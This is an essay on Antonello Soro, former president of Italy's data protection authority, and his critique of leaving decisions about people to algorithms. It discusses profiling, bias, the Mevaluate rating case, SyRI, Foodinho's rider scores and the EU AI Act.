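# Antonello Soro on algorithmic decision-making and the "dictatorship of the algorithm"

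## Who Antonello Soro is and where the phrase comes from

Antonello Soro (born 1948) is an Italian physician and politician who presided over the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, from 2012 to 2020. In speeches, interviews and articles, he argued that decisions about people, such as who gets hired, who gets a loan and who counts as a likely reoffender, should not be left to algorithms. He accepted the use of such software, but wanted people assessed by it to be able to find out how it reached its result, contest that result, and have a human review it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018, contains rules to that effect, and much of Soro's argument interprets them.

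Some commentators use the phrase "dictatorship of the algorithm" for what Soro warned about. In his main texts, he preferred "algocracy" (rule by algorithms) and the "blind determinism" of the algorithm.

### A dermatologist at the data protection authority

Soro comes from Orgosolo, in Sardinia. He earned a medical degree at Cagliari and practised as a dermatologist. He joined the youth movement of the Christian Democrats in the early 1970s, became mayor of Nuoro in 1979, and sat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, from 1994 to 2012. He led the Democratic Party's group there for two of those years. He therefore had no training in law or engineering when he joined the Garante, and his speeches draw on Foucault, Gramsci and the philosopher Byung-Chul Han about as readily as on case law.

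A board of four runs the Garante. In *"Data Privacy". Intervista ad Antonello Soro*, an interview for the news outlet Politico, Manancourt (2020) explained that each chamber of parliament picks two members and the four choose a president from among themselves. If they tie, the job goes to the oldest. The arrangement keeps the authority independent of the government of the day, but it also means nobody can replace the board until the parties agree on names.

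Soro's seven-year term should have ended on 19 June 2019, but parliament was slow to replace him. Ruben Razzante (2019), in *Gogna mediatica-giudiziaria*, mistook the May 2019 annual report for the last of Soro's presidency, as did *Antonello Soro, l'elogio del Garante nell'era della "algocrazia"*, a review of the speech on the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano. The handover was postponed to December, then to February 2020, and then again. When Soro presented another report in June 2020, he blamed a government crisis and then the pandemic, and told the president of the Chamber that parliament had prolonged the board's work "beyond every reasonable measure". The commentator Vincenzo Vita said more bluntly that the parties had failed to agree on who should sit on the new boards. Pasquale Stanzione, a former law professor, succeeded Soro later that year.

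### What the Garante can do

A government or parliament that drafts a law touching on personal data has to ask the Garante for its opinion, but is free to disregard it. In *L'universo dei dati e la libertà della persona*, Soro (2019) gave parliament a mixed account of how well this had worked. Legislators had improved the rules on the "citizens' income", a welfare benefit, after talking to the authority, but had put up more resistance over a plan to subject public employees in general to biometric checks.

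The Garante has stronger powers against companies and public offices. It can forbid a use of data, as it did with a planned "reputational rating" database, in which software would have calculated how trustworthy a person was in professional and economic life. Soro (2017), in *Persona, diritti, innovazione*, reported that decision to parliament, along with a fine of 11 million euros in a money-laundering case where the offenders had used stolen identities. Soro (2020), in *Protezione dati, emergenza, democrazia*, listed two more fines, of over 27 million and over 11 million euros, both for aggressive telemarketing. Manancourt counted Soro among a handful of European regulators who had imposed multimillion-euro fines under the GDPR. Soro told Manancourt that fines are never desirable and that an authority, like the state, should work to make itself useless.

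None of those three fines was for a decision made by software. In its early work on algorithms, the Garante took other actions, such as banning the reputation database and, in 2013, examining the *redditometro*, an algorithmic tool the tax agency ran on taxpayers' data to choose whom to audit.

When Soro explained in 2017 why a privacy regulator should have views on algorithms, he started with the scope of his office. The Garante protects one fundamental right in every area of life, while other Italian authorities each regulate a sector. By then, he said, every private and public activity relied on technologies "fed" by personal data. An algorithm that judges a person needs data about that person, so whoever supervises the data also has some influence over the judgment.

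In 2019 he gave the example of riders who deliver meals for online platforms. Many of them lack an ordinary employment contract and so fall outside much of employment law. But the platform still directs them with an algorithm that uses their personal data, and data protection law applies to that data whatever contract they have.

The same reasoning has a limit, because an authority whose mandate is personal data has much less power over data that are aggregated or identify nobody. Soro had already come close to this point in January 2017, when he worried that big data could lead to discrimination even where the data are of this kind.

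### A refused loan

A woman applies for a loan on her bank's website. She enters her income, job, address and debts, and the bank adds its records of her earlier repayments. A minute later, the website shows that her application has been rejected.

The algorithm is the set of instructions that led from the form to the answer, each exact enough for a machine to carry out. Programmers may have written every step themselves ("subtract ten points for a missed payment"). More often now, they have a program search the records of many thousands of past loans for traits that went together with default. In that case, nobody at the bank wrote down the rule that rejected her application, and reconstructing it may take some effort.

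In the middle of that minute, the software profiled her. It used her data to predict whether she would pay the money back, and expressed the prediction as a score. Nardocci (2021), in *Il Garante della privacy, l'algoritmo e la profilazione*, quotes the European definition of profiling, which also covers performance at work, health, personal preferences, reliability, behaviour and movements.

The refusal itself is the automated decision, because the software turned her down when her score fell below the bank's threshold and no employee looked at the file. If a loan officer had weighed the score against the rest of the application and then refused, the bank would still have profiled her, but a person would have made the decision. A decision can also be automated without profiling, as when software rejects every form with an empty field. The difference matters legally because Article 22 of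 the GDPR covers decisions made *solely* by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects.

The loan is one of Soro's own examples. In *Il draft di regolamento europeo sull'intelligenza artificiale*, Soro (2021) listed creditworthiness with the hiring of workers, the assessment of teachers and the rating of firms that bid for public contracts. He wrote that these decisions are less and less the product of human choice, and that we hand them to algorithms "almost as an act of faith". He called this delegation, an idea that recurs in nearly everything he published on the subject.

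### The texts, 2017 to 2021

Soro made most of his remarks about algorithms at two annual events, the Garante's January conference for European Data Protection Day and its president's presentation of the annual report to parliament later in the year. Each report is dated by the year it covers, so the "2018 report" is a speech from May 2019, which causes some confusion in citations.

The sequence begins on 30 January 2017 with Soro (2017), in *Big data e privacy. La nuova geografia dei poteri*. His main subject was the power of a few technology companies, but he also singled out artificial intelligence applications that make decisions using algorithms alone, with human involvement shrinking until it disappears. He closed with several questions, including who will guarantee that the criteria used to select, classify and decide are reliable and transparent. His report speech, which included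 the reputation database, followed in early June. Later in 2017, at an event for the twentieth anniversary of Italy's first data protection law, Soro gave his most concise reading of the GDPR in *Privacy digitale e protezione dei dati personali tra persona e mercato*. He said the Regulation requires that people be able to contest automated decisions and see how they are made, and that it opposes "unconditional delegation to the blind determinism of the algorithm".

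In January 2018, the year the GDPR began to apply, the Garante held a conference titled "Men and machines". In May, Soro (2018), in *Inaugurazione Corso di alta formazione Fintech e Diritto*, complained to an audience at the Italian Banking Association that policymakers had long underestimated the digital revolution and left the platforms to govern it. He gave the report speech, *Proteggere i dati per governare la complessità* (2018), on 10 July. In its best-known line, which Blitz Quotidiano's *Soro, Garante della Privacy* highlighted at the time, he described algorithms as "human opinions structured in mathematical form" rather than neutral syllogisms of calculation.

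That autumn the Garante also helped write the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which data protection authorities from around the world issued in Brussels on 23 October. It wrote the text with the French authority (CNIL) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The declaration shows that Soro's office was among the authorities that took up artificial intelligence early, two and a half years before the European Commission proposed a law on it, though as an institutional text it is not a guide to his own wording.

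The following January, in *Giornata europea della protezione dei dati personali 2019*, Soro (2019) discussed China's plans for a "social credit" system, which he described as a score for each citizen that would determine access to loans, professions and welfare. He returned to the theme in the speech of 7 May 2019, under the heading "Surveillance and algocracy", and argued that Europe could counter such systems with transparency of algorithms, the right to contest an automated decision, and human intervention. He published his book *Democrazia e potere dei dati* ("Democracy and the power of data") the same year.

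The speech of 23 June 2020 is largely about the pandemic. Soro wanted contact-tracing apps to trace "contacts, not people", and warned against the improvised delegation of complex and necessary tasks to technology alone. By September he was out of office. He and Stanzione are both credited with the preface to *Privacy 2030* (Buttarelli, 2020), a manifesto built on the ideas of Giovanni Buttarelli, the late European Data Protection Supervisor. Soro signed the article of 6 May 2021, which discusses the Commission's draft law on artificial intelligence, as former president. It is the last of his main texts on the subject and the most useful one to read, since it covers both what the GDPR already offered and what the new law would add.

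### Whose phrase it is

"Dictatorship of the algorithm" is older than any of these speeches. A 2015 article by the legal scholar Gianluigi Fioriglio, listed on the website of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia (Unimore), has the phrase in its English title. Another of his titles, in Italian, puts "dictatorship" in inverted commas and makes clear that he meant search engines and whether they rank pages neutrally. Paolo Zellini's book *La dittatura del calcolo* ("The dictatorship of calculation") has a similar title. *L'impatto dell'intelligenza artificiale in ambito giudiziario sui diritti fondamentali* (2024), a law article on artificial intelligence in the courts, cites the book for a definition of "algorithm".

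The phrase's link with Soro comes from the Blitz Quotidiano review of his May 2019 speech. The reviewer was very likely Vita, who wrote up Soro's reports there in other years, including 2017 in *La relazione del Garante della privacy bella e impossibile*. The reviewer wrote that "the dictatorship of algorithms" brings with it an outsized market in personal data and in the profiles companies draw from them, resulting in commercial conditioning and political pressure. This is the reviewer's own gloss, not a quotation from the speech. It is mainly about markets and propaganda, and hardly touches on decisions such as a bank's refusal of a loan.

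Soro did not use the phrase in his speeches of January 2017, January 2019, May 2019 or June 2020, his 2017 anniversary speech or his 2021 article. He may have used it in an interview or in the book, but without a dated instance it is safer to attribute it to his reviewers.

His own wording is sometimes milder than "dictatorship of the algorithm" and sometimes just as strong. The 2019 speech uses "algocracy" only in a heading and does not define it. In 2021 he wanted Europe to temper "algocracy with algorethics", an ethics for algorithms, and "temper" suggests something less severe than a dictatorship. But he also spoke twice in 2019 of a "digital totalitarianism", and in 2021 he feared that technology might become "the new Leviathan". He attributed the totalitarianism to China, where, in his account, the government rules and the algorithm is its instrument.

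Soro's most frequent word is "determinism", which he called "blind" in 2017, "total" in May 2019 and "algorithmic" in June 2020. The adjective "blind" was already in circulation. Blitz Quotidiano's *Internet e privacy suspiria dei big data*, on a conference that Soro had opened, quotes a newspaper headline about the algorithm's "blind power", though it is unclear whether he took the word from there. Determinism is a different complaint from dictatorship, because a dictator imposes his will, while a deterministic procedure has no will and computes what is to become of a person from what they have done so far, a task that people have delegated to it. When Soro writes of delegation, the subject of the verb is "we", which leaves the responsibility with the people who delegate, whereas "dictatorship" would shift it to the machine.

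Both sets of terms remained in use after his presidency. Blitz Quotidiano's *Garante privacy ovvero la tragedia della solitudine digitale*, about one of Stanzione's reports, again referred to the dictatorship of algorithms. In *Il Garante*, Razzante covered another of Stanzione's presentations to parliament and wrote of the need to steer digital change without giving in to "technological determinism".

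## Why Soro opposed leaving decisions to algorithms

Soro made his case against delegating decisions to algorithms piecemeal between 2017 and 2021. It has four premises: people are handing more and more decisions to software; they do so on faith; the resulting power gathers in companies that are not accountable to voters; and judging a person requires something that calculation cannot supply. The first is mostly an observation, and the argument depends mostly on the fourth.

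### Decisions that pass to software

In January 2017 Soro said the human role in algorithmic decisions was shrinking to the point of disappearing. In July 2018 he asked whether an algorithm may decide that some patients deserve treatment and others, with a poor prognosis, do not. In May 2019 he mentioned software that forecasts whether hospital patients will survive. He also mentioned "predictive" justice, in which some countries were starting to entrust algorithms even with decisions about guilt, liberty and punishment, which he said had seemed the last stronghold of human reason.

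Soro gave no figures, and his examples differ in how much of the decision they leave to software. In American bail hearings, for instance, software produces a risk score and a judge still decides. His 2021 list includes teachers. According to Fasano's *L'interpretazione estensiva della nozione di "decisione automatizzata"*, the Italian education ministry used a simple algorithm to assign teachers to schools under a 2015 reform. The ministry did delegate that decision to software, but the decision was about where teachers would work, while Soro had written about assessing how good they are.

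A defender of automation can also reply that many official decisions never involved much judgment. An official who adds up points for years of service, for example, has no more discretion than a program that does the same sum. *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico*, an article on recruitment by public bodies, discusses "serial" procedures, in which an office handles huge numbers of applications using facts it can verify. Lawyers accepted algorithms in these procedures from the start, as a way to meet the constitution's requirement of efficient administration (Article 97).

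Soro stated his premise too broadly. It matters only for decisions in which a person would otherwise have weighed one thing against another. The teachers' case shows that this distinction is not always clear, since a transfer to the other end of the country can upend a family even when it follows from an arithmetic rule.

### Faith, and what the software has earned

In 2021 Soro said that people delegate decisions to algorithms because they treat them as "digital oracles" and expect an objectivity that "all too human" decisions would not provide. He thought this faith hid the risk of discrimination.

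But trust in software is only faith if nobody has checked how well it decides. If it decides better than the loan officer or the judge, relying on it is sensible, and insisting on a human decision would mean that some people needlessly lose their liberty or are refused a loan. Soro partly conceded this in the May 2019 speech, saying that machines "can reduce the risk of errors" and of misused discretion, but he added that they cannot replace human evaluation.

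How much they reduce it depends on the case. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the classic result in favour of machines. It used New York City arrests to train a model to predict which defendants would misbehave if released before trial. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done, so the study made use of the fact that some judges release many more people than others do from similar caseloads. In its simulation, following the model could have cut misconduct by up to 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% without increasing misconduct.

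That was a simulation, and a later trial in a working court came out differently. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received a risk score in randomly chosen cases. The score did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions on cash bail. Decisions made by the software alone would generally have been worse than the judges' own, with or without the score. The two results are compatible because the tools were different. The New York model was built for the purpose from a very large local dataset. Dane County used an off-the-shelf tool that adds up points for nine factors, and public offices can buy that kind more easily.

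Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants whom the AI interviewed received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. Among those with a choice, 78% picked the AI. These results support Soro's concession, and perhaps also his worry about faith, since the applicants chose before anyone could have shown them that the AI interview would help. The experiment provides little evidence about delegation in his sense, because the firm automated only the interview.

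The second premise, that delegation is an act of faith, therefore holds only where nobody has compared the software with the people it replaces on the decision in question. Such comparisons are still often missing. None of this shows whether people or machines decide better in general.

### Companies that nobody elected

Soro's third premise, from his January 2017 speech, was that a very small number of companies hold a power that exists alongside the state's authority and nearly overwhelms it, while being less visible and not needing legitimacy as the state does. He cited Apple's dispute with the American police and a Google project to dissuade would-be extremists with the company's own content, which he considered a "re-educational" task that belongs to public authorities. He asked to whom the big technology companies answer for such functions, and by what standards.

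These are good questions, but they are not about refused loans. Banks, employers and ministries make most of the decisions on his list, and some of the worst European failures were the work of governments. Cerrina Feroni, in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Scoring Systems*, describes how the Dutch tax administration, which used machine learning to pick out suspected fraud, unlawfully demanded that about 35,000 parents repay childcare benefits. The Dutch government did answer to an electorate, and it resigned over the affair in January 2021, years too late for many of the families. (Cerrina Feroni is vice-president of the Garante, and so inherited some of Soro's cases.)

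A better version of the premise concerns shared suppliers. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that one arbitrary rejection may wrong nobody, but that the same arbitrary rule applied across a whole sector can shut a person out altogether. An applicant misjudged by one bank's formula can try another bank, unless both banks buy the same score. This can happen even if the supplier isn't a giant, and elections would do little to fix it.

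### What calculation leaves out

Soro's fourth premise, from May 2019, is that human evaluation is too complex for a machine to replace, and that democracy consists in participation, transparency and access, so people must have some access to the decisions made about them.

The first half is weak on its own. "Complexity" could mean that people consider many things at once, but machine learning does that well, and doing it doesn't seem to have helped New York's judges. The first half is stronger if evaluation means deciding what a prediction is for. A forecast that a patient has a 10% chance of surviving may be accurate and still leave open whether she should get the bed. Somebody has to decide whether to use survival as the criterion and how much weight to give it against need or age.

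In 2018 Soro said that delivery riders who take orders from an algorithm lack even a personal relationship with an employer against whom they could assert their rights. A rider whose shifts are cut by a foreman can at least argue with the foreman. Soro was less afraid that machines would take people's jobs than that they would turn workers into robots. Italian courts have since given riders' unions some leverage. Leggezero's digest of rulings, *I(T)A 2023*, reports that in April 2023 a Palermo court ordered a delivery platform to tell the unions how its algorithm assigns work.

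Yet a formula can also be more democratic than a person's judgment. Since 2002 the United States has ranked patients waiting for a liver largely by a score computed from blood tests, which estimates how likely they are to die within three months. Anyone can read the formula, and doctors and patients have argued over it in public and had it revised. The public can't examine or revise an individual surgeon's judgment in the same way. Soro's premise therefore supports requiring that people take part either in setting the rule or in reviewing its result, but it does not show that a person must make each decision.

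### The limit: scoring people

Soro wanted safeguards in most areas, but he wanted a ban on rating people as such. Cerrina Feroni quotes an October 2015 article in which he wrote that European law "forbids 'rating' any person in the absence of a public interest". That exception is broad, because any government that scores its citizens can say it does so in the public interest.

Soro used China as his example of where leaving decisions to algorithms leads. In January 2019 he said that its social credit system was still voluntary but would be compulsory from 2020. He said the score drew on citizens' purchases, the company they keep and what they post online, and that a high score worked like a loyalty card. He called this "life by points", in which algorithms permanently assess people using logic that people cannot understand.

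China did not introduce such a compulsory national score in 2020 and has not introduced one since. Vincent Brussee, in the book *Social Credit* (2023), describes a fragmented collection of databases and blacklists, much of it aimed at companies. Cerrina Feroni also reports that there is no comprehensive nationwide system, only local and sectoral experiments, though she also writes in the same article that each citizen receives a score. Soro seems to have conflated several different systems. The loyalty card resembles Sesame Credit, a commercial scheme from an affiliate of the retailer Alibaba, in which a score of 600 could secure a small loan. Some cities also ran points schemes. The harshest penalties, such as bans on flying, come mainly from blacklists, especially the courts' list of people who have not complied with a judgment.

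The correction matters to Soro's argument because a clerk can blacklist a debtor from a court file, without an algorithm. Blacklists can still be cruel, as were the screens he mentioned, on which one region displayed debtors' faces. China's actual practices are good evidence of what a state can do with shared records and few legal restraints, but much weaker evidence of rule by algorithm.

### Mevaluate

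The Italian reputation database whose ban Soro reported to parliament in 2017 was a closer match to "life by points". In June 2015 a group of linked organisations called Mevaluate wrote to the Garante about its plan for a web platform that would rate people and companies. Members would upload documents such as criminal records, tax certificates, court rulings, diplomas and awards for civic courage. Consultants would check that these were genuine, and an algorithm would turn them into a score with five parts: criminal, civil, tax, work and civic engagement, and education. *Rating reputazionale e diritto alla spiegazione* (Galli, 2023) describes a scale for people from A-A-A-100-100, the best possible score, to Z-Z-Z-0-0, the worst. Members could also open a "profile against" somebody else, and would earn royalties each time another user consulted a profile they had created.

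The Garante banned it on 24 November 2016. Soro signed the decision, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Piattaforma web per l'elaborazione di profili reputazionali* (2016), both as president and as rapporteur, the board member who presents the case. It is the nearest thing to his argument in legal form:

- Reputation is bound up with dignity, and a bad rating could exclude people from jobs and services. Comparable Italian ratings, such as one for companies' compliance with the law, rest on a statute. This one had none.
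- Consent was not free. Mevaluate wanted its members to put clauses in their contracts under which a worker or supplier who refused publication of documents would lose the deal.
- Nobody had shown that the inputs measured reliability. A medal for courage does not prove that its owner pays invoices.
- Mevaluate could not demonstrate that the algorithm worked, and the people it rated could not contest the result.

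Beyond the defects of this formula, the board also doubted whether anyone should leave a matter as delicate as reputation to an automated system at all.

Mevaluate appealed, and the Tribunale di Roma's *Sentenza n. 5715/2018* (2018) annulled most of the ban. The judge reasoned that private certification is widespread and that people don't need a statute to organise a rating service among themselves. In the judge's view, those who join also accept the algorithm, and the market will establish whether the formula is any good. The ban remained only for "profiles against" people who had never joined.

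The best liberal answer to Soro is that adults may agree to be scored, but it has two weaknesses. First, an applicant whose prospective employer insists on a rating has hardly agreed freely, and the judge herself allowed that such a clause might be unlawful for ordinary employees. Second, the market tests whether a rating is useful to those who consult it, not whether it is fair to the person rated, so a crude score may sell even if it wrongly excludes one good candidate in ten.

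The Garante took the case to Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione, whose *Ord. Sez. 1 Num. 14381 Anno 2021* (2021) set the judgment aside in May 2021. The judges held that the market was irrelevant because the question was whether members had validly consented, and nobody can consent to a calculation whose "executive scheme" and components they have no means of knowing. The Garante won on narrower ground than Soro's, since the order did not decide whether reputation is a suitable subject for a score.

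The case went on for two more years, so accounts that stop there make it look more like a vindication than it was. Galli reports that the case returned to Rome, where in June 2022 the court found Mevaluate's explanations inadequate because they covered which facts counted for more or less, but not how the system arrived at a result. Mevaluate appealed, and on 6 October 2023 the Cassazione ruled in its favour, holding that members need to know the procedure, in detail and without ambiguity, but not what score it will give them. Rapisarda (2023), in *Autodeterminazione informativa e trattamento algoritmico dei dati personali*, writes that the court recognised the consent as lawful and annulled the Garante's decision.

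Galli thinks the judges misapplied their own test. Even a later, fuller explanation of the formula did not reveal how Mevaluate chose the weight of each kind of fact, or why it multiplied some values and added others. Brutti (2024), in *Mito del consenso e rating reputazionale*, doubts more fundamentally that a right to an explanation is always an effective remedy. Brutti's criticism matters more for Soro's position, because Soro had objected to scoring people, while the courts treated the issue as one of disclosure. A company can meet a disclosure requirement by writing a longer document.

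### What the AI Act forbids

Soro had meanwhile found a more promising route to a prohibition in the European Commission's draft law on artificial intelligence. In his article of May 2021, published while the first Cassazione ruling was pending, he welcomed the draft's proposed bans on subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition and similar identification by the police. He wanted authorities to use those exceptions with "absolute rigour". He also read the scoring ban as a warning to Europeans, citing SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the country's courts had struck down.

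The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, kept these bans and added others. The new ones cover predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, reading emotions at work or in schools, and inferring characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. The Act also extended the ban on scoring to private companies, where the draft had covered only public authorities and those acting for them. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

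The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring is still narrower than what Soro wrote in 2015. The Act forbids scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics when the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. A score without those effects remains legal. The Act permits credit scoring and hiring software but regulates them as "high-risk" uses.

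The European AI Act's ban on social scoring might not cover Mevaluate, the one reputation-scoring platform that Soro banned. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. Galli points out that Mevaluate's system was an ordinary calculation following steps that a programmer had fixed in advance, and considers it an exaggeration to call it artificial intelligence.

### A prescription without a doctor

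A hypothetical case from dermatology, Soro's own field, tests his argument. Suppose a health authority lets an AI system prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions after they are made, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

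Here the human role would shrink on a fixed timetable, much as Soro predicted in 2017. But it is hard to call this faith when physicians check the first 500 patients' prescriptions and the worst likely outcome is irritated skin or a few wasted weeks. Even if physicians found no serious errors in those 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about six in a thousand, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. That may be tolerable for a cream, but it would be a poor basis for extending the same timetable to stronger drugs.

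In 2018 Soro asked for a human filter "at least in the last instance". Most patients after the 500th would get a prescription that no physician has seen. The scheme would still meet his condition if a patient who objects can get a physician to review her case and change the prescription, but not if the weekly sample is the only check left.

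## How Soro explained bias and discrimination in profiling

Soro's best-known sentence, that algorithms are "human opinions structured in mathematical form", closely resembles one by the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who called models "opinions embedded in mathematics" in her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Soro didn't mention her in his July 2018 speech, and he made a slightly different point.

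O'Neil was thinking mainly of goals, because whoever builds a model decides what counts as success. In a 2017 talk, she said that when she cooks for her family, she counts dinner as a success if her children eat vegetables, while her youngest son would judge it by the amount of Nutella. Soro was thinking of the designers' "preconceptions", which he said algorithms reflect to a greater or lesser extent. Italian lawyers use his word, *precomprensioni*, for the assumptions a judge brings to a text before reading it, so it need not mean prejudice.

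O'Neil's version covers more cases, because a designer with no relevant preconceptions still has to choose a goal. For example, a tax agency that wants to recover the most money will get a different list of suspects from one that wants to catch the most evaders.

The word "opinion" also fits a formula that people write by hand better than one that a program derives from past records. In the second case, people choose only the records and the goal. Soro allowed for this by also naming causes of bias in the data.

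### Wrong labels and old prejudices

Soro gave a medical example in the same speech. If someone has misclassified the cases an algorithm learns from to recognise a disease, its diagnosis will also be wrong, and the patient may die. Such an error becomes discrimination only if the wrong labels are concentrated in one group. If doctors have often missed a disease in women, for instance, their records list sick women as healthy, and a program trained on those records will miss it in women too.

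Labels can also mislead when every record is accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

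In October 2017, Soro mentioned two further causes, "spurious" inferences and unrepresentative data. He expanded on them the following May in a speech to bankers, which Blitz Quotidiano reprinted. He said that correlation does not always mean causation, so profiling can lead to wrong decisions about individuals. He added that financial products may become less available or more expensive for people who do little online, because companies have little information about them.

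In May 2019, Soro said that algorithms that are not free of prejudice about gender, ethnicity or class may replicate "in geometric progression" the discrimination they were supposed to end. A bank that copies one biased manager's habits into software for 500 branches multiplies the bias once, but a geometric progression needs feedback that multiplies it repeatedly. If restaurants and dentists evade tax equally often but inspectors visit twice as many restaurants, they will catch about twice as many restaurants. A model trained on those results may then lead the tax agency to send even more inspectors to restaurants the next year. The agency can break this loop by auditing some taxpayers at random.

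### What a postcode gives away

Soro claimed in January 2017 that profiling can discriminate even with aggregated or non-identifying data. It does so through proxies, which are pieces of information that stand in for a characteristic the software never receives.

A bank might not record ethnicity but still lower the score of everyone in postcodes where many borrowers default. A postcode's default rate is an average and identifies no one. But if, in a hypothetical case, 70% of an immigrant group lived in those postcodes, compared with 10% of everyone else, the immigrants would be seven times as likely to have their scores lowered, even if they had never missed a payment. Deleting the postcode may not help much if first names or shopping habits follow the same pattern.

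The Garante had already dealt with a similar problem in the *redditometro*, the tax agency's tool for choosing whom to audit. The tool estimated a household's income from its spending. When the agency had no record of an expense, it used the national statistics office's average for similar families in the area. As a result, it could presume that a frugal family spent, and therefore earned, as much as its neighbours. In November 2013 the Garante, with Soro as president, told the agency to stop attributing those averages to individuals.

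### The honest taxpayer

Tax was also the subject on which Soro most often had to answer the charge that privacy gets in the way of enforcement. In June 2020 he told parliament that some people had wrongly seen the Garante's search for a fair balance as an obstacle. Italian law had provided for profiling by tax risk since 2011, and he did not ask parliament to end it. He wanted the tax agency to leave out irrelevant data and correct errors in the algorithm, which he said would make audits more effective and respect citizens' right not to be "wrongly profiled as evaders". He also objected to a part of the latest budget law that limited taxpayers' rights over their data. If they could not have inaccurate data corrected, he said, the agency might misjudge how much they were able to pay.

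These invented figures show how many people this right could concern. A tool screens 1,000,000 taxpayers, of whom 2% are evaders. It catches 80% of the evaders and wrongly flags 5% of the honest taxpayers.

| | Evaders | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16,000 | 49,000 | 65,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 931,000 | 935,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The tool correctly clears 95% of honest taxpayers, but there are so many of them that they still make up three-quarters of the people it flags. It is still useful, because an inspector who picks names from its list will find an evader about 25% of the time, compared with 2% for names picked at random. A flag is therefore a good reason to look at someone's file, but it is far too weak to justify sending them a bill.

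The example also supports Soro's claim that accuracy helps enforcement. If better data cut the share of honest people flagged from 5% to 1%, the list would shrink to 25,800 names. An agency with enough staff for 20,000 audits would then catch about 12,400 evaders instead of about 4,900.

But privacy rules sometimes remove data as well as correct it. If the agency had to stop using bank balances and the tool then caught 60% of evaders instead of 80%, another 4,000 would escape. Somebody would have to decide whether the privacy was worth letting them escape. Soro said that public choices require mediation between interests, but in this speech he mostly described cases where those interests coincide.

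The totals also don't show who the 49,000 are. If they are spread evenly over the population, the tool is a nuisance to many people, but if most of them live in the same few neighbourhoods, it may be discriminatory.

### SyRI

In 2021, Soro cited the Dutch case of SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), in which neighbourhoods were central. SyRI was a legal instrument that let public bodies link their records to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The records could cover work, debts, property, education and fines, among other things. The software produced a list of people worth investigating. The government kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

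Several civil society groups and two individuals sued, and a trade union federation joined them. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the legislation violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. The court accepted that the state may fight fraud, but held that a state has a "special responsibility" when it applies new technologies and must strike a fair balance between their benefits and the intrusion. It found that this law did not do so because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and declared the legislation to have no binding effect.

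The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, but they noted that the authorities had used it only in "problem districts" and that it might make connections based on low income or an immigrant background. Because the government would not disclose the model, the court could not check whether it had dealt with that risk. *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, Nazir's summary for a campaign group, also refers to a risk of discrimination.

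Soro wrote that SyRI was liable to hit the weakest people through "socially selective monitoring". He quoted a description of it as a tool of the "surveillance state for the poor", which he attributed to the UN's high representative for human rights. The UN expert in the case was Philip Alston, the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty. According to ASIL (2020), he had warned the court of "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society".

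Soro's criticism of selectivity is fair, but it applies first to the officials who chose the districts. A program that screens only poor neighbourhoods will find fraud only there, even if it is perfectly accurate.

### Foodinho and Deliveroo

The Garante's best-known cases on the subject began under Soro. Its inspectors visited the food-delivery company Deliveroo in June 2019 and Foodinho, which belongs to the Spanish company Glovo, in July. The board under Stanzione decided both cases in the summer of 2021.

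Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) describes how Foodinho gave each rider a score from 0 to 100:

- 35% for working at times of high demand;
- 35% for "productivity", which included accepting orders within 30 seconds and checking in on time;
- 15% for customers' ratings;
- 10% for orders delivered;
- 5% for ratings by restaurants and shops.

Riders with higher scores could see the shift calendar earlier, so they had a better choice of work. Only negative ratings affected the score. The phrase "opinions in mathematical form" is almost literally true here, because somebody decided that working at busy times should count seven times as much as a restaurant's rating.

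Such a score could discriminate. A rider who looks after a child on Friday evenings would lose points, and a customer who dislikes foreigners could give a foreign rider a thumbs-down. The Garante did not establish that either had happened, but it found that Foodinho had taken no steps to check regularly whether its algorithms were accurate, to reduce the risk of discriminatory effects, or to prevent the discriminatory use of ratings. The company had also failed to give riders proper means to contest automated decisions, and had collected too much data, recording their position every 15 seconds. The Garante fined it 2.6 million euros over its handling of 18,684 riders' data.

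Euronews (2021) reported that the authority had ordered Foodinho to change its algorithms to avoid discrimination. The decision was a little less direct, giving Foodinho 60 days to start checking its algorithms' results and another 90 to finish.

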